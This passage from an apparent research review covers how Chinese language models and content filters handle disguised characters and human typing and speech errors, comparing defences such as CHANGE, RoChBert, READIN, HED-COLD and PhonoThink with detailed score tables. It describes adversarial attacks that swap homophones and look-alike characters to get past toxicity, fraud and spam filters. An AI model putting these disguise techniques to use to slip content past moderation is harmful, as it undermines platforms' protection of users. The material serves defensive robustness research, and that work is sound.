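CHANGE first uses a language model to estimate how probable each character is in its context and marks the least probable ones as suspects. In 您有筷递超时未取, a notice about an uncollected parcel, the suspect should be 筷 (kuài, "chopsticks"), which replaces 快 (kuài, "fast") in the word for express delivery. CHANGE then looks up the suspect's neighbours in the graph, such as 快 and 块 (kuài, "piece"), and appends them to the text with markers for the type of similarity. Finally, it restricts attention, the mechanism through which tokens in an encoder draw information from one another. Each appended character can exchange information only with the suspect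 it might replace, so the additions do not interfere with the rest of the sentence.

Unlike a spelling corrector, CHANGE does not have to choose one replacement before the classifier runs, but it does depend on correctly identifying which characters are suspect. *RoChBert* gives the example of 菠菜 (bōcài, "spinach") written in place of 博彩 (bócǎi, "gambling"). The two characters in 菠菜 strongly predict each other, so a language model may not flag either one.

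Fine-tuning alone gives the encoder little practice with the appended characters, so Xiong and colleagues first pretrain it a little further on text altered with the graph. The encoder is trained to detect replaced characters, predict hidden markers for the type of change, and restore hidden characters in the appended part. For an encoder of BERT's size, this takes about ten hours on eight graphics processors, far less than pretraining a new model, but it means that CHANGE is not purely a fine-tuning method.

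#### Results

The tests covered headlines (TNEWS), pairs of financial questions (AFQMC) and real text messages, many of them from fraudsters. For TNEWS and AFQMC, Xiong and colleagues altered the test data with their own graph and, separately, with Argot. The table gives F1 scores without and with CHANGE.

| Encoder | TNEWS, own graph | TNEWS, Argot | AFQMC, own graph | AFQMC, Argot | Real messages |
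|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-wwm | 50.7 → 53.9 | 49.6 → 52.9 | 64.4 → 68.0 | 59.4 → 62.7 | 82.8 → 85.9 |
| MacBERT | 52.3 → 55.4 | 51.5 → 54.2 | 66.8 → 69.0 | 61.5 → 64.2 | 84.7 → 87.0 |
| RoCBert | 54.9 → 56.9 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 67.1 → 69.1 | 62.1 → 63.0 | 85.9 → 87.6 |

The gains in the paper's tables average 2.7 points on text altered with the graph and 2.5 under Argot, but its text gives 1.2 and 1.0. Scores on clean text barely changed. About one point of these gains comes from the additions at fine-tuning, and the rest from the further pretraining. Leaving out any one of the three pretraining exercises lowered the scores on altered text by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Guessing the type of change mattered most for BERT-wwm and MacBERT, while detecting the replaced characters mattered most for RoCBert.

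CHANGE recovered more of the performance lost to its own graph's changes than to Argot, which also splits and reorders characters and uses synonyms. On AFQMC, the graph's changes lowered BERT-wwm's score by 4.5 points compared with clean text, and CHANGE reduced this drop to 1.5 points. Argot lowered the score by 9.5 points, which CHANGE reduced to 6.8.

CHANGE brought an ordinary BERT up to the level of unmodified RoCBert on the real messages. About 90% of the fraudulent messages in both the training and test data contained disguises, so this gain again adds to what the models learned from real examples. The gain is also uncertain, because the test set had only about 400 messages. RoCBert was the best of the three unmodified encoders on every altered test set and on the real messages, which supports Su and colleagues' results over the poor ones Feng and colleagues reported.

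### Plain adversarial training

It is fair to ask whether a graph is needed at all. Liu and colleagues adapted English attacks to Chinese and then used them for ordinary adversarial training. Their attacks replaced words in four ways:

- synonyms from the Chinese dictionary HowNet
- words that a language model predicts for the same position
- homophones, ignoring tone
- characters that share a component

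A fifth, composite attack tried all four. Each attack had two versions, one of which rejected altered text if its computed similarity in meaning to the original was below 0.9.

The researchers attacked 1,000 shopping reviews from a BERT classifier's training data and fine-tuned the classifier on the attacks that succeeded, so it learned from at most 1,000 altered texts. The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after this fine-tuning.

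| Attack | With similarity limit | Without limit |
|---|---|---|
| HowNet synonyms | 56.5 → 43.3 | 81.2 → 65.1 |
| Predicted words | 48.0 → 38.9 | 53.7 → 36.1 |
| Homophones | 49.6 → 35.9 | 74.1 → 40.8 |
| Shared components | 31.0 → 15.7 | 43.2 → 30.5 |
| Composite | 87.5 → 60.3 | 96.0 → 77.8 |

The study's headline reduction of up to 49.32% is relative, a fall from 31.0% to 15.7%. In percentage points, the largest gain was against homophones without the limit. The composite attack, which most resembles a person trying one trick after another, still succeeded in most cases.

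Liu and colleagues do not state clearly which attack supplied the training texts. One sentence suggests it was the composite attack with the similarity limit, in which case the training covered all four kinds of replacement. If they instead retrained a separate model for each attack, each model was tested on the same attack it was trained on. Either way, the results do not show protection against an unfamiliar kind of change. They also do not show whether the training reduced accuracy on clean text, because Liu and colleagues do not report that figure for the retrained model.

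The task may partly explain why so few examples helped. Replacing 不 (bù, "not") almost always flips the verdict on a review. In one example, 不好 ("not good") became 部好, where 部 (bù) means "department", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative with 99% confidence to positive with 89% confidence. A few hundred altered reviews probably contain many such cases, and a model can quickly learn the common substitutes for one character.

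Plain adversarial training did much worse than RoChBert in the RoChBert experiments. Even with attacks on all 9,600 training reviews, it reduced TextBugger's limited success rate only from 69.3% to 64.1%, compared with 34.9% for RoChBert. For PWWS, the rate fell from 67.7% to 50.3%, compared with 31.6% for RoChBert. The two studies used different attacks and reviews, so they do not settle how well plain training works in general. But RoChBert's comparison is more direct, and it supports using the graph and the unfinished attacks.

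### Costs and unfamiliar disguises

| Method | Work done once | Work for each new task | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGraph | Graph with 10,000 hand-labelled triplets | Train a classifier with two networks | TextBugger, users' disguised texts |
| RoChBert | Larger graph | Attack part of the training set, then fine-tune | Three attacks with the same kinds of substitute |
| CHANGE | Graph and about ten hours of further pretraining | Fine-tune on extended input | Own graph, Argot, real messages |
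| Plain adversarial training | None | Attack training texts, then fine-tune | Attacks with kinds of change used in training |

All three graph methods also add work whenever the model processes a text. CHANGE adds the most because it searches for suspect characters and lengthens the input. The lookup needs no training, and later researchers tried homophone graphs with large language models without any training.

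None of these experiments trained on some kinds of change and deliberately held back others. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) did so for text-message spam filters. A BERT model trained on a limited set of changes, including inserted characters, also withstood related changes it had never seen, such as extra spacing, and came within 2.3 points of a model trained on the full range. This protection was not enough against attacks that alter how characters are encoded. The changes differ from those in the Chinese studies, but the pattern resembles that of CHANGE, which helped most with the kinds of substitution recorded in its graph.

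Feng and colleagues also argue that adversarial training mainly defends against errors it has already covered, and they return to repairing the text before classification. Their repair model, LIMIT, proposes several corrections of a disguised sentence and learns to rank those closest to the original above the rest. On a test that mixed homophones, look-alikes, split characters and pinyin, its F1 for correcting errors was 81.2, compared with 71.2 for the next best system. Its F1 fell to 66.8 when the test also included inserted, deleted and reordered characters and unusual Unicode symbols.

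## Tests with errors made by people typing and speaking, 2023

The defences described so far learned mostly from errors made by programs. Researchers testing ordinary mistakes, rather than disguises, usually generated those with programs too. For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead paid people to type or read aloud the test items of four existing datasets, and kept the mistakes.

### What random swaps leave out

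Typists often pick a wrong but valid word, as the Weibo errors showed, while random swaps easily produce non-words. One of READIN's typists chose 历程 ("course") instead of 里程 ("mileage"), since *licheng* produces both. Another typed only the initials *yjl* for 要尽力 ("must do our utmost") and got 药剂量 ("dosage"), which has the same initials. A third typed *re* for *er*, which turned 第二 ("second") into 地热 ("geothermal"). Errors also depend on the software, because different input methods suggest different words for the same letters.

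In a sample of 240 keyboard entries, 56% of the errors came from picking the wrong word and 44% from typing the wrong letters. Substituting random homophones imitates only the wrong-word errors, and not very well.

Errors in spoken input depend on the speaker's accent. One speaker pronounced 花 (huā, "flower") with a falling tone, and the speech recogniser transcribed it as 画 (huà, "picture"). Recognisers also tend to replace unusual phrases with more common ones.

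Si and colleagues showed two people pairs of sentences, one with human errors and one with random homophones. The two people judged the version with human errors more likely to occur in real use in 87.5% of cases for typing and 86.3% for speech.

Realistic errors also make better training material, at least for spelling correctors. Hu and colleagues, who collected the Weibo errors, built a generator that imitates typing. It picks a word, sometimes alters its pinyin slightly, enters the pinyin into Google's input method along with the preceding text, and takes a wrong suggestion from the top of the list. A language model then discards results that read as well as the original, since they may not be errors. The table gives BERT's F1 for correcting characters in the Weibo posts after training on different kinds of artificial error.

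| Artificial errors | Artificial errors only | Followed by real errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.8 |
| Random swaps of similar characters | 19.6 | 64.5 |
| Speech recognition errors | 42.2 | 68.4 |
| Simulated typing | 46.7 | 70.4 |

Once BERT had real errors to learn from, the random swaps slightly lowered its score. The typing generator had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues set its mix of errors to match the Weibo posts. The generator leaves out typing by initials and typing on the nine-key pads that many people use on their phones.

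### How READIN collected its errors

Si and colleagues left the training data clean and had people re-enter only the part of each test item that a user would normally write. The table shows the average percentage of wrong characters across all versions of an item and, in brackets, the average across only the worst version of each item.

| Task | Re-entered text | Items | Keyboard | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
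| AFQMC: decide whether two financial questions mean the same | Both questions | 4,317 | 18.8 (27.5) | 30.9 (44.1) |
| CMRC2018: find the answer to a question in a passage | Question | 3,219 | 17.4 (26.9) | 25.1 (38.1) |
| CSpider: turn a question into a database query | Question | 1,034 | 17.4 (25.7) | 13.3 (21.8) |
| WMT2021: translate news into English | Chinese sentence | 1,948 | 17.7 (25.1) | 21.6 (30.8) |

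For the keyboard version, three people typed each item, one with Microsoft's input method, one with QQ's and one with Sogou's. They had to type about 40 characters a minute and could not correct anything. For the speech version, three speakers from different dialect groups read each item into a phone, in Mandarin but with their own accents and some background noise. A commercial speech recogniser from iFlytek turned the recordings into text.

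The error rate is the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to restore the original sentence, divided by the original's length in characters. One customer of the credit service Huabei asks 花呗怎么不能提额了 ("Why can't I raise my Huabei limit?"). A typist ran the syllables *ti* and *e* together, so 提额 ("raise the limit") became 贴 (*tiē*, "stick"). Restoring the nine-character original takes one replacement and one insertion, so the error rate is 22%.

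These rates are far higher than in ordinary writing because READIN keeps every slip that people would normally notice and fix. It is therefore a stress test, though the kinds of error are realistic.

Each item has three versions, so Si and colleagues report two scores. If the model's scores on the three versions are p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

average = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) ÷ 3, worst case = min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

and both are then averaged over all items. A model that answers two of the three versions correctly gets 0.67 for the average and 0 for the worst case. The worst-case score therefore shows how often the model copes with all three people who entered the same item.

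### Matching and non-matching questions

For AFQMC, Si and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained encoders, RoBERTa-wwm and MacBERT, on clean text. As one remedy, they doubled the training data by adding copies in which random homophones replaced some characters. As another, they ran the test questions through iFlytek's commercial spelling corrector. The table gives average accuracy in percent for pairs that mean the same and for pairs that do not.

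| System | Matching: clean | Keyboard | Speech | Non-matching: clean | Keyboard | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-wwm | 78.9 | 42.8 | 27.8 | 65.8 | 81.9 | 87.8 |
| With homophone training | 76.8 | 48.3 | 39.8 | 63.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| With corrector | 78.9 | 40.0 | 27.8 | 65.8 | 82.9 | 87.8 |
| MacBERT | 80.0 | 48.3 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| With homophone training | 77.9 | 53.2 | 45.4 | 64.3 | 74.4 | 75.7 |
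| With corrector | 80.0 | 44.5 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 78.5 | 87.8 |

Errors made the models much worse at recognising matching questions and better at recognising non-matching ones. In the worst case, the models without either remedy recognised only 15% to 19% of typed matching pairs and 5% to 6% of spoken ones. Si and colleagues explain that the models rely partly on how many characters two questions share. Typing errors reduce this overlap, so the models more often label pairs as different, which happens to be correct for non-matching pairs.

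Homophone training has the opposite effect, making the model more likely to label any pair a match, because it teaches that two questions can mean the same even if some characters differ. Most of the apparent protection comes from making fewer missed matches but more false ones. Si and colleagues overstate the benefit by taking higher accuracy on matching pairs as a sign of robustness, as long as clean accuracy does not suffer much. When matching and non-matching pairs count equally, RoBERTa-wwm's accuracy is 72.3% on clean text, 62.3% on keyboard errors and 57.8% on speech errors, where guessing would give 50%. Homophone training raises the last two figures only to 62.4% and 59.0%. MacBERT gains a little more, 1.3 points on keyboard errors and 3.3 on speech errors.

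The corrector made both models worse at recognising matching questions typed on a keyboard, probably because it handles the two questions separately and may change the same word in two different ways, which further reduces their overlap. On speech it made almost no difference, and RoBERTa-wwm's scores were identical to two decimal places. The speech recogniser already produces plausible word sequences, so a spelling corrector detects few errors in them.

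### The other three tasks

On reading comprehension, RoBERTa-wwm found the exact answer to 69.8% of clean questions, 60.8% of typed ones and 56.0% of spoken ones. Homophone training lowered these scores to 59.3%, 53.0% and 48.3%. The gap between clean and typed questions narrowed from 8.9 points to 6.3, but only because the clean score fell further. Si and colleagues do not explain the loss. Perhaps the homophone substitutions also damaged the training passages, whereas in the test only the questions contain errors.

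The share of correct database queries fell from 44.9% to 28.9% with keyboard errors and to 33.4% with speech errors. Translation quality fell from 23.2 BLEU to 16.4 with keyboard errors and to 16.7 with speech errors. Here the corrector did help with typed input, raising the scores to 30.2% and 17.6 BLEU, but it recovered only 9% and 18% of the loss. It again did almost nothing for speech.

Si and colleagues write that speech did more harm than typing on every task except database queries. By their figures, translation is also an exception, even though the spoken sentences contain more wrong characters. This may be partly because typing by initials can garble several words at once. The sentence 要尽力防止病毒在社区进一步扩散, "We must do our utmost to prevent the virus from spreading further in the community", appears in one translation test as 药剂量发展病毒在社区进一步开始, which begins with "dosage develops virus"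 and ends with "begins". Of its 15 characters, 7 are wrong. The spoken version has only two wrong characters, 经历 (jīnglì, "experience") for 尽力 (jìnlì).

### Sub-character models on human errors

Si and colleagues also compared their pinyin tokenizer, which builds tokens from spelt-out syllables, with one that uses frequent character sequences. The table gives their accuracy at matching AFQMC questions, with the worst case in brackets.

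| Tokenizer | Clean | Keyboard | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 75.8 | 49.6 (22.0) | 42.2 (19.3) |
| With homophone training | 69.8 | 49.4 (25.7) | 46.4 (23.0) |
| Pinyin | 74.0 | 50.9 (23.4) | 45.2 (21.2) |
| With homophone training | 73.7 | 54.2 (29.4) | 52.9 (28.1) |

The pinyin tokenizer alone gained only one to three points. The paper in which Si and colleagues introduced it reports a lead of about one point on speech over the simplest alternative, one token per character. Homophone training helped it much more and reduced its accuracy on clean text by almost nothing. Perhaps a model that receives syllables can learn one general rule about homophones, while other models have to learn each pair of characters separately.

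There is no corresponding table for non-matching questions, so part of this gain may again come from the model answering "same" more often. The tokenizer seems to be the version with an index. The version without an index is unaffected by exact homophones, but it is still vulnerable to READIN's mistyped letters, changed tones and missing characters because they change the syllables it receives.

### Training the corrector on its own mistakes

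iFlytek's program was only one corrector, and correctors can themselves be made more robust. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and Exploitation*, did this with adversarial training. Their attack computes a margin for each position in a sentence:

margin = score of the correct character − highest score of any other character

A small margin means that the corrector has low confidence. The attack starts there and substitutes the similar-looking or similar-sounding character that the corrector rates highest. In the tests, it could change about 2% of the characters, or one in a sentence of average length from SIGHAN15, the collection of learners' errors. Li and colleagues first pretrained the correctors on 9 million sentences in which a program had replaced a quarter of the characters, mostly with similar ones. They then added the sentences altered by the attack, with their corrections,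 to the training data.

On SIGHAN15, a corrector based on BERT had an F1 of 74.4 on the learners' errors, but only 13.7 when the attack added errors of its own. Pretraining raised these scores to 78.0 and 26.9, and adversarial training raised them to 78.2 and 36.0. Averaged over three correctors and three sets of learners' essays, pretraining added 4.3 points on the original errors. Adversarial training then added 3.4 points under attack but lowered scores on the original errors by 1.0. Pretraining therefore accounted for the improvement on human mistakes, and the adversarial examples mainly protected against the attack that had produced them.

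Artificial swaps helped here but did not help Hu and colleagues. This may be because learners make more errors that result in non-words, as random swaps do, and because Li and colleagues had only about 6,000 sentences with human errors to train on, compared with 30,000 labelled Weibo sentences.

### Would a better corrector be enough?

Existing correctors are far from perfect, so the language model that receives their output still encounters errors. They also transfer badly to other kinds of text. *ChineseErrorCorrector3-4B* (2025) compared correctors and reported that two based on BERT-style encoders had an F1 of about 0.83 on SIGHAN15 but only 0.13 and 0.21 on MCSC, a collection of medical text. Correctors also helped little in the TextShield and RoCBert experiments, where the errors were disguises.

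Correcting errors is difficult partly because the right correction often depends on facts about the world. In *Knowledge-Augmented Question Error Correction for Chinese Question Answer System with QuestionRAG*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asked the way to 湖南市大. The user meant 湖南师大, Hunan Normal University, but a language model changed the name to 湖南四大, which does not exist. In another question, the model fixed the misspelt name of Rupert Murdoch but also changed the wife he had remarried to his ex-wife.

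Qiu and colleagues gave the model web search results, similar questions and descriptions of people and places, then trained it with rewards for exact corrections. This lowered the share of wrong characters from 16.1% to 9.0% on questions from a commercial service, most of which were chosen because they contained errors. The same model without the extra information or training lowered it only to 15.4%. Even with both, more than half of the errors remained when the questions reached the answering system.

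Correctors do best on narrow tasks with plenty of training data from the same platform. *GUIDE*, which learned from 180 million queries and short texts on the video platform Kuaishou, cut the share of misspelt search suggestions there to 0.40%, from 2.01% with the previous corrector. On a public set of queries with far less training text, its F1 was only 0.49. Treating syllables such as *zi* and *zhi* as the same, to allow for regional accents, made its corrections less accurate overall. Its developers warn that a false correction in search suggestions often does more harm than a missed typo. For instance, 钱途 ("money prospects") is a deliberate pun on 前途 (qiántú, "future prospects"), so correcting it changes the user's meaning.

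A robust model does not have to settle on one reading before it starts the task, and many tasks do not require every word. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?*, replaced 5% of the characters in Chinese reviews with mostly similar ones, and GPT-3.5's accuracy in judging the reviews fell only from 85.2% to 84.8%. Errors harmed translation more, lowering scores by 0.7 BLEU points at 5% and 5.3 at 15%. A corrector is therefore a useful addition where it rarely makes false corrections, but a robust model is still needed.

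### The limits of READIN

READIN used errors entered by people, so it could show how well a defence works when wrong letters, wrong choices, accents and missing characters all occur together, and how much the result varies from one user to the next. Si and colleagues did not compare human errors with random ones at the same error rate, so READIN does not show that human errors are harder. Some of the steep losses may reflect how many characters are wrong. In other scripts, random errors may be harder than human ones. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which did not include Chinese, found that models performed better with typos modelled on real keyboards than with random edits.

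The ten speakers were between 32 and 64 years old, and none came from the south-eastern coast, where many people speak Cantonese, Min or Wu. The typists used computer keyboards rather than phones. They copied finished sentences, so they could not reword anything or show which characters they would confuse in their own writing.

READIN's speakers also read written text aloud, so its recordings contain hardly any of the sentence structure typical of speech. In English, Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found that simulated transcripts of speech did more harm than simulated typos on arithmetic and programming tasks, mainly because of that structure. Homophones did almost no harm.

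READIN's results also come from older models, the encoders and translation systems of the early 2020s, and large language models may react differently. The closest recent test is in Japanese, which also uses Chinese characters and a similar way of typing them. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, tested eleven language models on multiple-choice questions. Replacing words with homophones lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 points, but the homophones came from a short list of words. Swapped or wrong keystrokes, which the input method then converted into nonsense, lowered it by 4.7 and 6.7 points. A program simulated these errors too.

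READIN provides evidence about accidental errors, not disguises, because none of its participants were trying to deceive a filter. Si and colleagues published the original recordings, so others can repeat the speech tests with newer recognisers and models.

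## Homophones and large language models, 2024 to 2026

Large language models are trained on far more text than BERT was, much of it informal, such as forum posts, jokes and deliberate misspellings. This text already contains many homophones written in place of the intended word. If that exposure were enough, the models would not need training on artificial errors.

### Artificial disguises and real ones

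*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 4,582 social media posts, half of them offensive. A program replaced 30% of the characters in each post with homophones. Many of the inoffensive posts also contain swearwords, so a model could not succeed just by spotting swearwords. Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a prompt stating the task, but fine-tuned three smaller open models on COLD, a labelled collection of posts about race, gender and region.

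They measured F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Xiao and colleagues measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts. GPT-4o had the highest score on both the original posts (0.796) and the disguised ones (0.727), but also the largest drop. The smaller models' scores fell from about 0.69 to about 0.67.

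A program that follows a dictionary makes fairly predictable substitutions. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, instead collected 500 comments from the Chinese platform RedNote in which users had replaced words with similar-sounding text. Half of the comments in this collection, PCR-ToxiCN, are offensive, and the other half are jokes or typos, such as 我不李姐, literally "I don't Miss Li", where 李姐 (lǐjiě) stands for 理解 (lǐjiě, "understand"). Most comments substitute other Chinese characters, but some use letters or digits, such as 88 (*bābā*) for "bye-bye".

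The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, flagged 155 comments. It was right about 136 of them and missed another 114 offensive ones:

- precision = 136 ÷ 155 = 0.877
- recall = 136 ÷ 250 = 0.544
- F1 = 2 × 0.877 × 0.544 ÷ (0.877 + 0.544) = 0.672

This F1 covers only the offensive comments, which makes it hard to judge. A program that flagged all 500 comments would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, almost the same as o3-mini. But it would classify only half of the comments correctly, while o3-mini classified 73% correctly.

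The figure also cannot be compared with the macro F1 in *ToxiCloakCN*. GPT-4o's macro F1 on the real comments, calculated the same way from Guo and colleagues' counts, is 0.683, against 0.727 on the artificial disguises. The real comments therefore seem somewhat harder, although the posts differ in other ways too.

False alarms were rare. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 6 of the 250 harmless comments, even though all of them contained a substitution. The TextShield and AdvGraph tests could not measure false alarms on users' posts, because those posts were all toxic or negative. The models did worse at catching offensive comments, especially those that replaced one Chinese character with another. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 0.574 on these, compared with 0.891 where the writer had used Latin letters.

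### Knowing a sound and using it

*Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) found that ignorance of how characters sound is not the main reason models miss disguised words. The study asked models for the pinyin of characters with a single reading. GPT-4o was right about all the frequent characters it was given and 99% of the less common ones. Three Chinese students scored 98% on the frequent characters and 72% on the less common ones.

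In a harder test, a program replaced every character of a four-character idiom with a homophone, and the model had to restore the idiom. For example, 仁截帝聆 should become 人杰地灵 (rén jié dì líng), which praises a place for its outstanding people. The nonsense version is unlikely to occur in any training text, so a model cannot just remember the answer. Yue and colleagues also tested the two steps separately, from characters to pinyin and from pinyin to the idiom. The table gives accuracy in percent.

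| Model | Homophones to idiom | Homophones to pinyin | Pinyin to idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 | 95.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 56.3 | 97.2 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.1 | 95.5 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4o | 61.8 | 99.6 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 97.7 | 100 | 100 |

If Qwen2.5-72B goes through the pinyin, it should succeed in about 0.955 × 0.954, or 91%, of cases. When asked directly, it succeeded in 35%. The model can usually do each step but seldom combines them on its own.

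Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often convert the characters to pinyin without being told to, which explains much of their lead. The students restored nearly all the idioms without such help. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and scores rose with model size, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably do better.

However, the question in this test is explicitly about sound. Reasoning helps much less in content filtering, where the task is to detect offensive comments. When Guo and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to think step by step, its F1 on the real comments fell from 0.597 to 0.533. One comment, read literally, describes a building as sheltered from the wind. GPT-4o's reasoning treated this as an ordinary description with no homophones and missed the insult, even though the prompt included a warning that the text might contain homophones.

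Language models owe part of their apparent skill with homophones to memory. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, collected popular internet homophones such as 鸭梨 (yālí, "pear") for 压力 (yālì, "pressure"). DeepSeek-R1 restored 83% of them without context. When the researchers replaced one character with another of the same sound and tone, as in 鸭黎, it restored only 64%. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 22% to 10%. Informal training text therefore prepares a model better for established substitutions than for new ones.

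### The dispute over pinyin prompts

If models know the sounds but do not use them, adding the pinyin to the prompt should help. Xiao and colleagues concluded that it hurts performance, while Guo and colleagues concluded that it recovers much of the lost accuracy. The table gives F1 scores on disguised text, with Chinese prompts. The first four rows show macro F1 and the last two show F1 for offensive comments, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

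| Model | Test | Text only | Text and pinyin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | ToxiCloakCN | 0.666 | 0.638 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, fine-tuned | ToxiCloakCN | 0.669 | 0.649 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | ToxiCloakCN | 0.669 | 0.651 |
| GPT-4o | ToxiCloakCN | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4o | PCR-ToxiCN | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | PCR-ToxiCN | 0.627 | 0.668 |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Xiao and colleagues write that pinyin lowered every model's scores, but in their own figures only the fine-tuned models did worse. Pinyin raised GPT-4o's scores with both English and Chinese prompts.

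Fine-tuning may be the reason. These models learned from COLD posts accompanied by pinyin, which adds no information to the characters in an undisguised post. The training therefore did little to teach the models to rely on pinyin when the characters are misleading. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B had no such training and followed the prompt.

Both prompts asked the model to consider the pinyin together with the text, although Guo and colleagues also defined what counts as offensive. The difference in data may matter more. A real comment often disguises only the decisive word, and its pinyin can then reveal the meaning, whereas nearly a third of all characters in the artificial posts were wrong. Guo and colleagues also left tones out of the pinyin, which suits real disguises because many change the tone.

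Adding pinyin to the prompt helped GPT-4o modestly on the real comments, where it caught 16 more offensive comments and raised 3 more false alarms. On the undisguised posts in *ToxiCloakCN*, pinyin lowered GPT-4o's macro F1 from 0.796 to 0.763. A filter that mostly processes ordinary posts could lose more than it gains by adding pinyin to every prompt.

In a third test, Ma and colleagues supplied pinyin to models that had to restore internet homophones in a sentence. The scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did not change, and two smaller models lost about two points each. The prompt in this test already named the word to restore and asked for its homophone. Perhaps pinyin helps in a content filter mainly because it leads the model to consider the sound, which this prompt already required.

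### Fine-tuning on HED-COLD

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, trained models on pairs of original and disguised sentences. They made the pairs from 10,000 COLD sentences, both offensive and inoffensive:

1. They entered each word into Google's input method, by its pinyin or by its code in the shape-based method Wubi, and kept up to three suggestions other than the word itself.
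2. A program replaced words with these suggestions. For instance, 东北 (dōngběi, "the north-east") became 东百 (dōngbǎi).
3. A language analysis tool helped rearrange the sentences, for example by exchanging two clauses.
4. An encoder turned the original and the new sentence into vectors, and the program discarded pairs whose cosine similarity was below 0.6.

Human judges checked a sample of the remaining pairs and found that about 96% had kept their meaning and tone. The resulting collection, HED-COLD, has 7,000 sentences for training and development and 3,000 for testing.

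Wu and colleagues' method is a form of fine-tuning, though they call it pretraining. The model first receives an original sentence and learns to judge whether it is offensive and to explain its meaning. It then receives the disguised version and learns to give the same judgement and explanation. For practical use, they add an output layer that reduces the answer to 0 or 1. The training data combined the 7,000 disguised sentences with 25,726 original ones.

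The method aligns spelling, sound and meaning by giving two spellings the same answer, so the model has to find what they have in common, which is usually the sound. It uses neither pinyin input nor a contrastive loss like RoCBert's. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the model learns a general link through sound or just many individual pairs.

#### Scores on COLD

The baselines are the same models fine-tuned on COLD alone. The table gives accuracy in percent without and with the homophone training.

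| Model | Original COLD sentences | Disguised sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3 → 82.1 | 52.4 → 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 → 82.7 | 72.3 → 85.8 |
| BERT | 81.5 → 82.2 | 80.7 → 82.8 |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4 → 83.8 | 81.4 → 83.7 |

The large gains are all in the Qwen models, whose baselines were poor even on clean text. The smaller one flagged 96% of the offensive sentences, but more than half of its flags were wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model that does worse than BERT after the same fine-tuning has probably not learned the task properly, so much of the improvement may have little to do with homophones. Before the new training, the disguise lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's scores by only about one point, and the training raised them by two.

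The F1 scores of the Qwen models call for more caution. On disguised text, Qwen2.5-7B's F1 rises from 0.653 to 0.876 after training. But the precision, recall and accuracy reported before training are consistent with each other only if F1 refers to a class containing about 40% of the sentences, and the values reported after training only if that class contains about 60%. The 0.653 is probably the score for offensive sentences and the 0.876 the score for inoffensive ones.

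Wu and colleagues also left out one step at a time when preparing the data for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on disguised text fell from 85.8% to 82.1% without the rearranged sentences, 80.2% without the homophones and 74.9% without the similarity filter. Even without homophones, the model was almost 8 points more accurate than the baseline, which is more than half of the total gain. The translation experiments of 2018 showed a similar pattern. The drop without the filter suggests that pairs in which the meaning has changed can cancel most of the benefit of the good ones.

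#### Scores on ToxiCloakCN

The ToxiCloakCN posts are a better test because a different program disguised them. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned some of the same models as Xiao and colleagues but got lower baseline scores. The table gives F1 on the disguised posts.

| Model | COLD only, Xiao and colleagues | COLD only, Wu and colleagues | With homophone training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLDetector, based on BERT | 0.582 | 0.566 | 0.658 |
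| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.666 | 0.599 | 0.702 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.669 | 0.547 | 0.718 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.669 | 0.650 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 0.624 | 0.725 |

The training adds 7 to 17 points to the first four models when measured against the baselines of Wu and colleagues, but 4 to 8 points against those of Xiao and colleagues. The smaller gain is the safer estimate. The two papers give identical scores for these models on the undisguised posts, so it is unclear why the baselines differ only on the disguised ones.

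The training slightly improved all the models' performance on undisguised posts. Oddly, the trained models did better on the disguised posts than on the originals. Perhaps this is because the disguise also hides swearwords that might otherwise cause false alarms in inoffensive posts.

GPT-4o scored 0.727 on the same disguised posts without fine-tuning, about the same as the best trained model. The training therefore seems most useful for small models, which are cheaper to run on large numbers of posts. Wu and colleagues did not test their models on the real comments in PCR-ToxiCN, so it is unknown how much of the gain carries over to disguises made by people.

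### PhonoThink's staged training

HED-COLD teaches a model to reach the right verdict but not necessarily to name the word the writer meant. In *PhonoThink*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to restore that word by reasoning about pronunciation. Their example is 冰阔落喝起来真爽, "Iced *kuoluo* tastes so refreshing", where 阔落 (kuòluò) stands for 可乐 (kělè, "cola"). The model should find the word that does not fit, write its pinyin, list words that sound similar and choose the one that suits the sentence.

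The training has two stages:

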